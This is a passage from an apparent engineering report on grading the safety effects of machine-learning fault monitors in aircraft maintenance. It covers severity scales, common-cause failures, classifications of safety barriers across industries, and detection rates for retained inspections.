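| Spurious | No safety effect | MINOR-- | MINOR-- |
| Late | No safety effect | MINOR- | MINOR- |
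| Lost, hidden failure | No safety effect | Minor | Major |
| Lost, evident failure | No safety effect | MINOR- | MINOR- |
| Erroneous | No safety effect | Minor | Major |

Lost monitoring of a hidden failure gets the full severity of that failure because the aircraft may fly with the failure indefinitely. Erroneous monitoring also gets the full severity because, in the worst case, the wrong repair causes the monitored failure. If the failure is evident, the crew will report it even without an alert, so Bieber and colleagues grade lost monitoring the same as late monitoring. They add that the grade for lost monitoring could be lower if staff can easily tell that the monitor has stopped, because staff could then return to periodic inspections.

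The hypothetical backup pump, with its P-F interval from flight hour 1,050 to hour 1,350, illustrates all four grades. In this example, its designers rate its hidden failure as major.

- **Spurious, MINOR--.** An alert comes at hour 900, and mechanics replace a healthy pump.
- **Late, MINOR-.** The alert comes at hour 1,340, too late to replace the pump before it fails, but the airline can ground the aircraft or, if the rules allow, fly for a limited time with the pump switched off.
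- **Lost, major.** No alert comes, and the aircraft flies on without a working backup.
- **Erroneous, major.** The alert comes at hour 1,100, but the mechanic replaces a valve and leaves the worn pump in place.

A correct alert at hour 1,400 also counts as lost and is therefore graded major, even though the aircraft has flown only 50 hours with the failed pump by then. This grading is conservative because the table treats a short delay the same as an alert that never comes.

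### The two added levels

Bieber and colleagues added MINOR- and MINOR-- to the standard scale to cover conditions that do not affect people or the crew's workload but reduce the safety margin, significantly for MINOR- and slightly for MINOR--.

Bieber and colleagues concluded from the Boeing 787 incident that spurious and late monitoring can both affect safety, even though the part is healthy after a spurious alert and the airline knows about the fault after a late one. In that incident, earlier false alerts had led staff to doubt the warning, and a deferred check then left the leak in place. False alerts also lead to more maintenance, and every extra job is another chance for a mistake. Bieber and colleagues therefore grade spurious monitoring MINOR--, and late monitoring one step higher because staff may wrongly put off the repair.

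The added levels do not fit the FAA's definitions well. The FAA already classes a slight reduction in the safety margin as minor and a significant one as major. Read literally, those definitions would make late monitoring major even when the monitored failure was only minor. Bieber and colleagues avoid this only by using "significant" in a weaker sense than the FAA does. They also set no likelihood limits for the new levels. The levels do, however, keep spurious and late monitoring on the list of hazards that need a barrier, because ReMAP's method requires further action for every hazard except those with no safety effect.

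The rows for spurious and erroneous monitoring are also in tension. Erroneous monitoring gets the full grade because mechanics might cause the failure while doing the wrong job. But a spurious alert also sends mechanics to do an unnecessary job, and they might damage the part in the same way. Spurious monitoring seems to get a lower grade because this damage would take a second mistake, which makes it less likely. Severity and likelihood are supposed to be separate judgements, though. An analyst who graded both conditions by their worst outcome would also grade spurious monitoring of a major failure as major.

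### The argument for a ceiling at major

The table stops at major because, according to Bieber and colleagues, the failure of a single component on a modern aircraft is almost never hazardous or catastrophic. No monitoring failure in the table is therefore worse than major. They do not set out the reasoning step by step, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. A monitor affects the aircraft only through maintenance that people do, or fail to do, because of it.
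2. The worst result is therefore the monitored failure itself.
3. The monitored failure is the failure of a single component, which on a modern airliner is almost never worse than major.
4. A monitoring failure is therefore at most major.

This conclusion matters because the FAA tolerates major failures 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones. A developer might hope to show that a learned model rarely causes a major effect, but nobody has the billions of hours of flight records needed to test a model against the limit for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

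### Effects outside the monitored failure

The first premise is sound for a monitor whose alerts go only to maintenance staff on the ground. Some monitors also notify the flight crew, as the on-board system does in ReMAP's own model of the maintenance process. A false cockpit alert could lead pilots to shut down a healthy engine without a mechanic being involved. The FAA treats the loss of a cockpit warning as itself a major failure unless the applicant shows otherwise, and it also asks for an assessment of nuisance alerts. The monitor's hardware can also do harm directly, for instance if a new pressure sensor leaks. The analyst can address both problems by assessing cockpit alerts and hardware separately and keeping the ceiling for alerts that go to maintenance.

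The second premise is harder to defend, because maintenance can damage more than the part it is meant to fix. Mechanics often have to disturb other components to reach the one they need, and in the 787 incident a routine fan replacement ended in a loss of cabin pressure. A false alert about a part with no safety effect could send a mechanic to work next to a part that does have one. The job could also injure the mechanic, and the FAA says designers should consider such risks to ground staff while an aircraft is in service. So the first column of ReMAP's table, in which every grade is "no safety effect", is correct only if the maintenance task is harmless.

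Every maintenance task carries this risk, including the inspections that a monitor replaces. A monitor that removes 100 intrusive inspections and adds five unnecessary repairs has therefore probably reduced the number of maintenance errors. That improves the overall balance of risk, but it does not support the ceiling. Severity concerns the worst outcome of a single false alert, which may still be worse than the monitored failure.

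The severity of the monitored failure can also change from flight to flight. Losing one of two air-conditioning systems is a modest problem while the other works, but the 787 took off with the other one already disabled. If designers graded the failure assuming both systems were available, the grade was too low for that flight. Grading the failure for the worst configuration in which the airline is allowed to fly would fix this.

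### Components without a backup

The FAA's ban on single failures that lead to catastrophe strongly supports the third premise, that a single failure is almost never worse than major. But the FAA allows a single failure to have a hazardous effect if it is rare enough, so the premise's claim about hazardous failures depends on how manufacturers usually design aircraft.

The ban also leaves out some failures that an airline might well want to monitor. It does not apply to uncontained rotor failures, in which pieces of an engine's spinning parts break through the casing, or to the strength of the main airframe. Separate rules cover these. The argument would therefore not apply to a monitor for cracks in an engine disc, even on a modern airliner.

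Helicopters are a clearer counterexample. A main rotor gearbox may have no backup, and the fatal Super Puma accident in 2009 happened because one broke up. According to minutes of an international meeting on maintenance policy, published by EASA, most monitored helicopter components relate to failures in categories 5 and 8, the two that concern safety.

Bieber and colleagues could reply that they were writing about airliners and that an analyst can add columns for hazardous and catastrophic failures. This works for the lost (hidden) and erroneous rows, which have the same severity as the monitored failure. But for components without a backup, the late and evident rows need new grades based on what the crew could still do. Late monitoring gets a low grade because the airline can keep the aircraft on the ground or fly with the part switched off, but a crew cannot switch off the main gearbox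 in flight. Lost monitoring of an evident failure gets a low grade because the crew will notice and report the failure, but that will not save them if the first sign they notice is the gearbox breaking up.

On airliners, the approval process helps keep a ceiling on how severe a monitoring failure can be. The International Maintenance Review Board Policy Board's *Amendment to IP180 to clarify system features to be certified* (2021) describes an extra level of analysis in MSG-3 for deciding where health monitoring can be used. According to minutes published by EASA, failures in categories 5 and 8 fall outside its scope, so planners who follow this route cannot rely on a monitor for the most dangerous failures. Monitoring failures on airliners may be at most major partly because the industry has limited what monitors may replace, and relaxing those limits would weaken the ceiling.

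### Hidden failures in combination

The limits do not catch every dangerous combination of failures. The inertial units are in category 9, so they are eligible for the extra analysis, and Bieber and colleagues' source uses them as an example of components that could benefit from monitoring. Yet losing three of them would be hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA warns more generally that failures that are minor or major individually can be hazardous or catastrophic together.

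A hidden failure is dangerous mainly because it can wait for a second one. For many combinations of this kind, the FAA wants the failure rate of the hidden part, multiplied by the time for which it could stay failed, to be no more than 1 in 1,000. Suppose a backup fails once per 100,000 hours on average and mechanics check it every 100 hours. The chance that it has already failed is then at most about 1 in 1,000. If the main system fails once per million hours, the likelihood of losing both is

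10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour,

which just meets the limit for a catastrophe. Now suppose a monitor replaces the check but cannot detect this fault, and nobody finds out for 10,000 hours. The chance that the backup has failed rises to about 1 in 10, and the likelihood of losing both rises to 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit. In ReMAP's table the lost monitoring is still only major, because the table grades the failure of the backup alone.

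The FAA's 2011 guidance has a safeguard for this example. When two failures would together be catastrophic and one of them is hidden, it calls for a mandatory maintenance task, so an airline could not drop the check. Combinations of three or more failures have weaker protection. The guidance allows an ordinary MSG-3 task to replace the mandatory one in some cases, but warns that MSG-3 may produce no task when three or more failures are involved.

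### One model watching several units

Machine learning makes combinations of failures more worrying because one model usually watches every unit of the same type. Suppose a model misses 10% of degraded inertial units. If its misses were independent, it would miss all three of a set of degraded units with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. But if it misses only units with a kind of wear absent from its training data, and the three units always share the same kind of wear, the probability is 1 in 10. The average miss rate is the same in both cases, so a test that reports only this average would not show the difference.

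This is a common-cause failure. The FAA's definition of a single failure includes any set of failures that designers cannot show to be independent. If the same wear disables three units and the same blind spot hides that wear, the analyst cannot treat the loss of each unit as a separate, minor event.

Several facts can be cited in defence of the ceiling, but they only make the combination of failures less likely and do not change its severity. The model's blind spot does not make the units fail; they still have to wear out, and three will seldom do so on the same flight. If the crew would notice the second unit failing, the sequence stops before the third. Airlines may also have units of different ages on one aircraft, which spreads the failures out over time.

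A better defence is that ReMAP's table was meant only to grade the monitoring of one component, and that the aircraft's wider safety assessment should deal with combinations. The FAA does require such an assessment to look for common causes, including design errors and sensors that feed several systems. On this reading, the ceiling still holds for each alert function on each unit, but not for the model as a whole. To grade the shared model, an analyst has to consider what happens if it misses the same degradation in every unit it monitors, which for the four inertial units would be hazardous or catastrophic.

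### One wrong instruction across a fleet

A faulty monitor can also affect many aircraft at once. Suppose engineers misread a new kind of alert and tell mechanics to adjust a valve the wrong way. The mechanics do this on 100 aircraft, leaving each with a hidden major failure. Suppose also that the second failure that would make it dangerous occurs once per 100,000 flight hours, and that each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year. Each affected aircraft then has about a 3% chance of a dangerous event in a year, so the airline should expect about three such events a year across the 100 aircraft.

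When several aircraft have the same fault, the likelihood changes but the severity does not, because the severity scale describes the effect on one aircraft, which is no worse off because others share the fault. But the likelihood limits are averages over all the aircraft of a type, so they can hide a cluster of failures. An error that affects 100 aircraft in one month could look acceptable when averaged over decades of flying by the whole type, even though the airline would face several dangerous events in a single year.

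Redundancy does not protect an aircraft if the same erroneous instruction reaches several of its redundant units. When mechanics make the same wrong adjustment to a main pump and its backup during one hangar visit, they remove both layers of protection. For this reason, the FAA includes maintenance errors in its examples of common causes. To grade the severity of an erroneous instruction, an analyst therefore needs to know how many redundant units on one aircraft it will reach before anyone checks the result.

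## What a safety barrier is and how barriers are sorted

ReMAP's method requires a safety barrier for every hazard graded above "no safety effect". Engineers use "barrier" loosely, for anything from a firewall to a company policy, so an analyst first has to decide which measures count as barriers.

### What counts as a barrier

Rausand's textbook *Risk Assessment* lists about a dozen other names for barriers, including countermeasures, defences, safeguards and layers of protection. Definitions also vary. The psychologist James Reason (1997) counted any means of keeping people and assets safe as a defence. Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, compared usage in several industries and found no common definition. He proposed that a barrier is any measure, physical or not, planned to prevent, control or mitigate an accident or other unwanted event. Reducing risk must be at least one of its purposes.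 Preventing an event means making it less likely, controlling it means limiting its extent or duration, and mitigating it means reducing its effects.

Sklet also separates the barrier *function*, which is the task, from the barrier *system*, which carries it out. If the function is to find wear in the pump, the system might be a mechanic with an inspection camera. The camera alone is only a barrier *element*, because it cannot find wear without someone to use it.

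Almost everything could count as a barrier under a definition this wide, so Sklet requires a barrier function to have a direct and significant effect on the event or its consequences. Anything with at most an indirect effect is a risk-influencing factor. For example, an independent check of a mechanic's work is a barrier, but the checker's competence is a risk-influencing factor.

### The bow-tie diagram

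Safety engineers often draw barriers on a bow-tie diagram. *Multi-modal Rail Crossing Safety Analysis* (Goulart, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses one for level crossings. The knot of the tie is the *top event*, the moment when people lose control of a hazard, such as a long trailer getting stuck on the tracks. *Threats* that could cause it, such as a humped crossing, are on the left, and *consequences*, such as a collision with a train, are on the right. Preventive barriers go between the threats and the top event, and mitigating barriers go between the top event and the consequences.

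Here is a bow-tie for the hypothetical backup pump, whose failure the crew would not notice:

```
 THREATS                     TOP EVENT               CONSEQUENCES

 Bearing wear ---[A]---+                   +---[C]--- Months of flight
                       |                   |          without a backup
                       +--- Backup pump ---+
                       |       fails       |
 Dirty fluid ----[B]---+                   +---[D]--- No pressure if the

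main pump fails too

 A  Fault monitor and timely repair     C  Periodic test of the pump
 B  Fluid filter                        D  Emergency pump
```

The same measure can be preventive on one diagram and mitigating on another, depending on which event the analyst chooses as the top event. Sklet gives the example of a system that shuts down a plant when the pressure gets too high. If the top event is a gas release, the shutdown helps prevent it. If the top event is the excess pressure, the shutdown comes afterwards and limits the damage. Both disputes at the end of this section depend partly on this choice.

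### The fault monitor as a barrier

The fault monitor is one of the barriers on the pump's bow-tie. Sklet also treats monitors as barriers. In his drawing of a process-plant accident, condition monitoring for corrosion is the first of nine barriers, and escape routes are the last. *Common safety barrier definitions*, from the International Union of Railways (UIC), includes networks of detectors for overheated axle boxes (the housings of the wheel bearings).

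An alert is only part of such a barrier. According to chemical-industry guidance that Sklet cites, an active barrier generally needs a sensor, a decision and an action. A fault monitor supplies the sensor and some of the decision, but the action is a repair that somebody else has to carry out. Sklet also describes a classification by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, in which a *functional* barrier, such as an interlock, physically or logically blocks the next step until some condition is met. A *symbolic* barrier, such as a warning sign, works only if somebody interprets it and acts on it. A maintenance alert is a symbolic barrier. The Boeing 787 that lost cabin pressure in 2017 had been sending a correct alert for ten days, but the alert did not prevent the aircraft from flying.

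Measures that protect the monitor are therefore barriers that protect another barrier, which several authors whom Sklet reviews call secondary barriers. Among them, Schupp distinguishes primary hazards, which harm people directly, from functional hazards, which damage something that keeps people safe. Corrosion is a functional hazard because it hurts nobody until the pipe leaks. A missed alert likewise does no harm unless the part fails. A secondary barrier therefore matters only as much as the monitor it protects. A missed alert matters little if mechanics still check the pump every 100 hours, but a great deal if the airline has replaced that check with the monitor.

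### Three barriers against one missed alert

Bieber and colleagues introduce their three kinds of barrier with a hazard from the KLM session: a fault exists, but the data team raises no alert because the threshold is not met. The result is lost monitoring, which is at most major on their scale. Suppose that the backup pump's anomaly score has climbed to 0.7 and that the threshold is 0.8. Bieber and colleagues propose three measures:

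- **H1, a human barrier.** The airline keeps a conventional inspection of the pump in its maintenance programme, but at a longer interval than before. The mechanic looks at the pump itself, so the threshold makes no difference.
- **A1, an assurance barrier.** Engineers improve the threshold, perhaps lowering it to 0.6, and check that the new value works.
- **T1, a technical barrier.** A second algorithm estimates the pump's degradation in parallel, and the team compares the alerts from the two.

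The measures have different weak points. H1 works without the sensor or the model, but it needs a mechanic to look at the right time. A1 helps only with the kinds of wear that engineers have records of, because they need those records to check the threshold. T1 can catch a fault that the first algorithm scores too low, unless both algorithms rely on the same faulty sensor.

Bieber and colleagues also write that the measures work in different ways: H1 would reduce the effect to "no safety effect", A1 would make a missed fault less likely, and T1 could lower the severity.

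### How EASA groups these measures

Bieber and colleagues match their three kinds of barrier to mitigation groups in EASA's first AI roadmap, *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* (2020). The roadmap has four building blocks, so they regrouped some of the contents. They took the interface between people and the AI system out of the block on general trustworthiness analysis and joined it to the block on explainability, which is the ability to give people an understandable account of how a system reached its output.

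In 2023, EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* kept four blocks but divided explainability between two of them, according to who needs the explanation.

| ReMAP's kind | Group in the first roadmap, as ReMAP lists it | Closest block in the 2023 roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human-system interaction and explainability | Human factors for AI, including explanations for end users |
| Assurance | Learning assurance | AI assurance, including explanations for developers and auditors |
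| Technical | AI safety risk mitigation | AI safety risk mitigation |

In 2023, the fourth block is still the trustworthiness analysis, which now includes the safety assessment and serves as a gate to the other three blocks.

The new division suits ReMAP's scheme better than the old one. The first roadmap gives the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. A developer who discovers such a shortcut before release can correct the training data, which is assurance work. A maintenance specialist who sees that an alert is based on one implausible sensor reading can question it, and so act as a human barrier.

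H1 fits less well because a mechanic who inspects a pump without consulting the model is not interacting with an AI system. H1 fits more naturally in the aviation guidance on health monitoring, under the monitor's intended use and the plans for doing without it.

The technical group remains the least developed. EASA intends it for cases in which nobody can open the "black box" far enough, and the 2023 roadmap describes it in two sentences. Bieber and colleagues suggest that this is because certification authorities prefer to set assurance objectives rather than prescribe a particular technical solution. In 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace, they cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. A set of EASA slides links safety risk mitigation to much more autonomous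 systems, whose decisions people cannot override. A monitor that advises maintenance staff is far less autonomous, so a developer who wants to add a second algorithm will probably find little guidance in EASA's material.

### Classifications in other industries

Norway's offshore regulator, then called the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA), sorted the parts of a barrier rather than whole barriers in its *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017). It distinguished technical elements (equipment), organisational elements (people with defined roles) and operational elements (the actions those people must take). PSA summed this up as "Who does what with which equipment?" For instance, to relieve the pressure in a leaking section of a plant, an operator in the control room (organisational) starts the release (operational) using a panel and valves (technical).

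Asking PSA's question about T1 shows a gap in the ReMAP label. ReMAP labels T1 "technical", but if only one of the two algorithms raises an alert, somebody has to decide what to do about the pump. Unless the airline names that person and sets a time limit for the decision, the second algorithm may have no effect. PSA revised its memorandum partly because oil companies had concentrated on equipment and paid too little attention to what people contribute.

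Two of ReMAP's three kinds of barrier are common elsewhere. *Standardization of barrier definitions*, from the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP), has hardware and human barriers. Iddir (2012), in *Identify and characterize the safety barriers in place*, reports that the French industrial-safety institute INERIS has three categories, including human and technical barriers. ReMAP's third kind, assurance, is unusual. Sklet tabulates nine ways of dividing physical from non-physical barriers, and the class closest to assurance in any of them is for administrative or management measures. The closest match may be in UIC's railway report, *Classification of safety barriers to improve safety and interoperability*, which has a class for evaluating performance because it follows the management cycle of plan, do, check and act.

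### Equinor's three roles for AI

All these schemes sort the measures around a monitor. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, ask where the AI application itself belongs. They work for the Norwegian energy company Equinor, and they describe three roles:

1. The application is itself a technical barrier element, for example because it shuts down equipment when an accident begins.
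2. It affects how well technical barrier elements perform, for example by watching their condition and picking out anomalies.
3. It affects how well people perform safety-critical tasks, for example by diagnosing the state of a plant when the control room is flooded with alarms.

Ringstad and colleagues call the application in the second and third roles a "performance shaping factor", which is close to Sklet's risk-influencing factor. A monitor on a backup pump would usually have the second role, because the backup is a barrier and the monitor helps keep it working. The monitor is therefore not a barrier in this scheme, whereas Sklet and UIC count comparable monitors as barriers.

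The disagreement seems to depend on whether anything else would find the fault. While mechanics keep inspecting the pump, the monitor only supports their work, and Equinor's description is reasonable. Once the airline replaces the inspection with the monitor, nothing else looks for wear in the pump. The monitor and the people who act on its alerts are then the barrier, even though the software hasn't changed. Maintenance credit can therefore change a monitor's role, and an assessment done for the old role no longer covers it.

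Ringstad and colleagues list new problems that AI can bring into a barrier system. Some are technical, such as a model that gets worse as its input data drift. Others are human or organisational. Users may trust the AI too much or reject it, responsibilities may become unclear, and staff may lose skills. Ringstad and colleagues also criticise many approaches to AI risk for treating human oversight as the ultimate barrier and simply assuming that it is feasible. Their paper is conceptual and does not test the framework on an accident or an installation. They say that practical tools still have to be developed.

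### Which barriers to prefer

Some safety standards rank measures as well as sorting them. Under the machinery standard ISO 12100, designers first try to make the machine inherently safe, then add guards and other protective devices, and rely on instructions and warnings only for the risk that remains. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, similarly starts with eliminating the hazard and ends with signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. *Risk plus barriers = safety?* gives a reason to try elimination first. Preventing events and protecting against their outcomes both rely on barriers, and the paper argues that barriers are necessary but reactive, and cannot guarantee safety by themselves.

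PSA normally prefers measures that reduce likelihood over measures that reduce consequences. It also prefers passive barriers, such as a firewall, over active ones, and barriers that activate automatically over those that need a person to act.

Taken literally, these rankings put a redesigned pump that does not wear in this way ahead of H1, A1 and T1. ReMAP takes the aircraft as given, so it does not consider redesign. The rankings also seem to favour T1 over H1, but the case for this is weak. PSA prefers technical elements because they are always in place and can process many signals quickly, but it concedes that people cope better with unforeseen situations. A missed alert may well come from a kind of wear that nobody foresaw, and speed matters little when the wear takes 300 flight hours to destroy the pump. PSA recommends comparing the options for each situation, and often dividing the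 work between people and machines.

### Whether assurance is a barrier

The argument against calling A1 a barrier is that a barrier, by Sklet's rule, acts directly on the sequence of events, and assurance work does not. Engineers finish checking the threshold before the monitor enters service, and when a score of 0.7 later fails to trigger an alert, their test results do nothing to stop the pump from failing. If both premises are true, A1 is only a risk-influencing factor.

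This view has good support. Sklet's examples of risk-influencing factors include testing gas detectors, which looks very much like testing a fault monitor. PSA says a procedure or a job safety analysis may be useful but is not a barrier element. An article in The Bridge (2023) that adapts PSA's approach to cybersecurity also leaves out measures that only affect how well a barrier performs.

PSA also worries that if everything helpful counts as a barrier, nobody can set verifiable performance requirements for barriers. A related danger is double counting. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of worn pumps and A1 reduces this to 5%. An analyst who uses the 5% figure and also credits A1 as a separate barrier that halves the misses will get 2.5%, which no evidence supports.

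A defender of ReMAP can accept the first premise and reject the second. The events that lead to a missed alert begin long before the flight, when engineers select records and train the model. If they then test the model, find that it overlooks worn pumps and refuse to release it, they have interrupted that sequence directly. Sklet's drawing of the process accident includes barriers of this sort, such as a leak test that reveals a badly assembled pipe joint but, like the model test, acts only before operation begins.

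Sklet counts a leak test as a barrier but the testing of a gas detector as an influence, because the pipe joint is part of the accident sequence he is analysing, while the detector is one of the barriers against it. A fault monitor can be in either position, depending on the top event. If the top event is "the pump fails", the monitor is a barrier and A1 only improves it, but if the top event is "no alert comes", A1 is itself a preventive barrier. Bieber and colleagues analyse monitoring failures, so they are right to call A1 a barrier. But an analyst who then estimates how often the pump fails should count A1 only once, through the monitor's miss rate.

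This defence works best for the half of A1 that checks the threshold, because a check can block a bad threshold. Improving the threshold is more like thickening a pipe wall. Schupp would call even that an "inherent" barrier, though many engineers would call it better design.

### Whether a barrier can lower severity

Bieber and colleagues say that with H1 in place, the missed alert has no safety effect. That is true only if the inspection falls between the start of detectable wear and the failure, the mechanic notices the wear, and the airline repairs the pump in time.

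H1 can fail because of its timing alone. As with the engine bearing, checks every 500 hours can all fall outside the pump's P-F interval. The pump fails at hour 1,350, and mechanics would find the failure at hour 1,500, after 150 hours of flight without a backup. This is a serious limitation because H1 by definition has a longer interval than the original inspection. In ReMAP's terms, such an inspection would at best turn lost monitoring into something like late monitoring, because it limits how long the aircraft flies with the fault. That would justify a grade of MINOR-, but not "no safety effect".

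Even a well-timed inspection can fail. Suppose the monitor misses a worn pump once per 10,000 flight hours, and mechanics find 90% of the pumps it misses. The worst outcome is still a hidden major failure, but it now happens once per 100,000 hours. On this view, H1 makes the severe outcome ten times less likely without changing its severity.

Grading a missed alert by assuming that the inspection works is defensible, because every severity grade is based on the assumption that some other protection works. Designers grade the loss of the backup pump as major rather than catastrophic because they assume that the main pump is still running. If analysts had to assume that every other safeguard had failed, almost every fault on an aircraft would be catastrophic and the scale would be useless.

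But designers do not stop there. They also assess the loss of both pumps as a separate case with its own grade and likelihood. If analysts treated H1 in the same way, they would record two cases:

| Case | Severity | Rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No alert, but the inspection finds the wear in time | No safety effect | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| No alert, and the inspection misses the wear | Major | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

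Bieber and colleagues give only the first case. The omission matters because their method requires nothing more once a hazard has no safety effect, so the assessment would leave out the remaining major failures. In this example, those failures occur at about the highest rate the FAA allows for a major failure, and nobody would check whether the 90% was right.

PSA distinguishes a barrier's *functionality*, its effect on events assuming that it is present, from its *integrity*, its ability to be in place and intact at all times. "No safety effect" is a claim only about H1's functionality, and an analyst also needs to know about its integrity.

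The claim about severity is weaker for T1. If the second algorithm detects the wear, staff get an alert in time, so monitoring was never lost and there is no severe outcome to make less severe. T1 appears to lower severity only if the analyst treats the first algorithm's failure to alert as the whole hazard. It is simpler to treat the two algorithms as one monitor that misses fewer faults, in which case T1 lowers likelihood.

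A change to the aircraft could lower the severity more clearly. If the designers added a third pump, losing the backup might be only minor. Missing the alert about that loss would then also be minor, because in ReMAP's table a missed alert about a hidden failure gets the same grade as the failure itself.

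## Human barriers such as retained inspections and expert review

A human barrier is a task performed by a person that can catch a monitoring failure. The retained pump inspection is one example. Bieber and colleagues also describe an expert's review of alerts, the crew's own detection of failures, and a return to conventional maintenance when the monitor is not working.

### What each task can catch

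In a retained inspection, a mechanic examines the part on a schedule, whatever the monitor shows. This is the only one of the four tasks that can find hidden wear when a working monitor raises no alarm.

Expert review begins only after the monitor raises an alert, so it cannot catch faults the monitor misses. At KLM, a technical specialist consults the engineering team before turning an alert into a maintenance task. The specialist can reject a false alert or choose a better repair, but may also reject a genuine alert by mistake. In the earlier example of 100,000 flights, the monitor raised 90 genuine alerts and 1,998 false ones. If the specialist rejects 90% of the false alerts and 10% of the genuine ones, mechanics receive 81 genuine alerts and about 200 false ones. The genuine share rises from 4% to 29%, but the specialist has dismissed nine faults that the monitor found.

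The result of a review depends on who does it. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) draws on interviews with plant operators about predictive maintenance. The operators expected that a single supervisor handling many alerts for a whole series of machines would lack the experience that comes from maintaining the plant every day. The operators have an interest in keeping the work, but their concern also applies to ReMAP's planned data team, which would interpret the data without handling the aircraft.

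Crew detection needs no extra task because pilots and cabin crew already notice faults from their instruments, unusual aircraft behaviour, and pre-flight and post-flight checks. They report these faults to the same technical specialist. Crew detection helps only with evident failures, and usually only after the part has failed. It also isn't always independent of the monitor, because if the cockpit gauge and the monitor share a faulty sensor, both may look normal.

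Fallback means returning to conventional maintenance when the monitor stops working. Bieber and colleagues propose more preparation as severity rises. At MINOR-, they suggest checking that maintenance staff can detect a loss of data. At minor and major severity, the airline should also have back-up procedures that its staff can carry out.

The fallback inspection must also happen early enough to allow a repair. Suppose a part fails 200 flight hours after its wear becomes detectable, and the airline needs 40 of those hours to arrange a repair. In the worst case, the wear becomes detectable just after the monitor stops, which leaves 160 flight hours to notice the outage and inspect the part. If staff check the data link once a week and the aircraft flies 80 hours a week, 80 of those 160 hours may pass before anyone notices the outage.

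| Human barrier | False alert | No alert, hidden failure | No alert, evident failure | Wrong repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained inspection | No | Yes, if well timed | Yes, if well timed | Yes, at the next inspection |
| Expert review | Yes | No | No | Sometimes |
| Crew detection | No | No | Yes, after the failure | Only if the failure is evident |
| Fallback | No | If staff know the monitor is down | If staff know the monitor is down | No |

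### How often a retained inspection finds the fault

Suppose the P-F interval is again 200 flight hours, and a mechanic who inspects the part during that time has a 90% chance of noticing the wear. The wear may become detectable at any point between inspections.

If mechanics inspect every 150 hours, at least one inspection always falls within the 200 hours, and in a third of cases two do. The chance of finding the wear before failure is

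2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.93.

If they inspect every 600 hours, only a third of the worn parts get an inspection in time, and the chance falls to

1/3 × 0.9 = 0.30.

In general, let *L* be the P-F interval, *T* the inspection interval and *q* the chance of detection per inspection. Divide *L* by *T*, and call the whole-number part *n* and the remaining fraction *r*. The share of degradations that mechanics find in time is

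(1 − *r*) × (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ) + *r* × (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺¹).

| Inspection interval | 90% detection per inspection | 60% detection per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 99% | 84% |
| 150 hours | 93% | 68% |
| 200 hours | 90% | 60% |
| 600 hours | 30% | 20% |

The right-hand column allows for overconfidence, because the KLM specialists worried that mechanics who trust the monitor might inspect less carefully. The drop in detection from 90% to 60% is an assumption to illustrate the possible effect. At a 600-hour interval, it reduces the share of faults found from 30% to 20%. Better inspectors can't make up for the long interval, because even perfect detection would find only 33% of faults.

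Overconfidence is a particular problem for this barrier because the inspection matters most when the monitor has missed the fault. In those cases, the mechanic has seen no alert and has some reason to expect a healthy part. If an airline measured its mechanics' detection rate partly on components with active alerts, it would probably overestimate how often they detect faults without an alert.

The calculation is optimistic in other ways. It treats two inspections as independent, but a crack behind a bracket may escape both, in which case inspecting every 150 hours finds at most 90%. Early wear is usually harder to see than late wear. If an airline needs 40 hours to arrange the repair, finding the wear ten hours before failure is too late. Counting only the first 160 hours of the P-F interval lowers the figures to 91% for inspections every 150 hours and 24% for inspections every 600 hours.

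Widely spaced inspections still have some value for hidden failures. If a part wears out and fails between two inspections 600 hours apart, and anyone who looks would see the failure, the aircraft flies with it for at most 400 hours, and 200 on average. Without the inspections there would be no such limit.

### Intended use in medical software

Bieber and colleagues turned to medicine for a rule that links severity to how people use a system's output. The rule comes from *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), published by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a member, presents the same scheme on its web page *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*.

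The scheme has four categories, from I (low impact) to IV (very high impact). The category depends on the patient's condition and on what the software's output is for:

| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive care | Inform care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software *treats or diagnoses* if people or devices will act on its output immediately or soon. It *drives* care if it guides the next step by helping with diagnosis or treatment, or by identifying early signs of disease. It *informs* care if it presents options or gathers information without triggering near-term action. For example, IMDRF puts in category IV software that classifies a skin lesion as malignant or benign. Software that photographs the lesion and tracks its growth, to add to what a doctor already knows, is in category III.

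Bieber and colleagues read the table as a rule that doesn't reduce severity for treating or diagnosing, but reduces it by one level for driving and two for informing. The rule fits the top two rows. In the bottom row, informing is only one category below diagnosing because category I is the lowest.

They attribute the reduction to people implicitly acting as barriers. When the software only informs a doctor, the doctor has time to analyse the output and correct it. In intensive care, however, nurses and doctors have to react immediately to an alarm that may be false.

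IMDRF makes a similar point, but mostly in its definitions of the patient's condition. It says that treatment for a serious condition is normally not time-critical, which gives the user a chance to detect a wrong recommendation. It treats a serious condition as critical if lay people will use the software without specialist support. The rows therefore already partly reflect how well a person can check the output. An analyst who picks a lower row because the user has time to think counts the same check twice if they also credit that user's review as a barrier.

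IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (January 2025) adds to the scheme without replacing the table. It advises manufacturers to assign the category before they apply any risk controls. Under that approach, a retained inspection added as a safeguard would not lower the category. The analyst would credit it later, when estimating the remaining risk.

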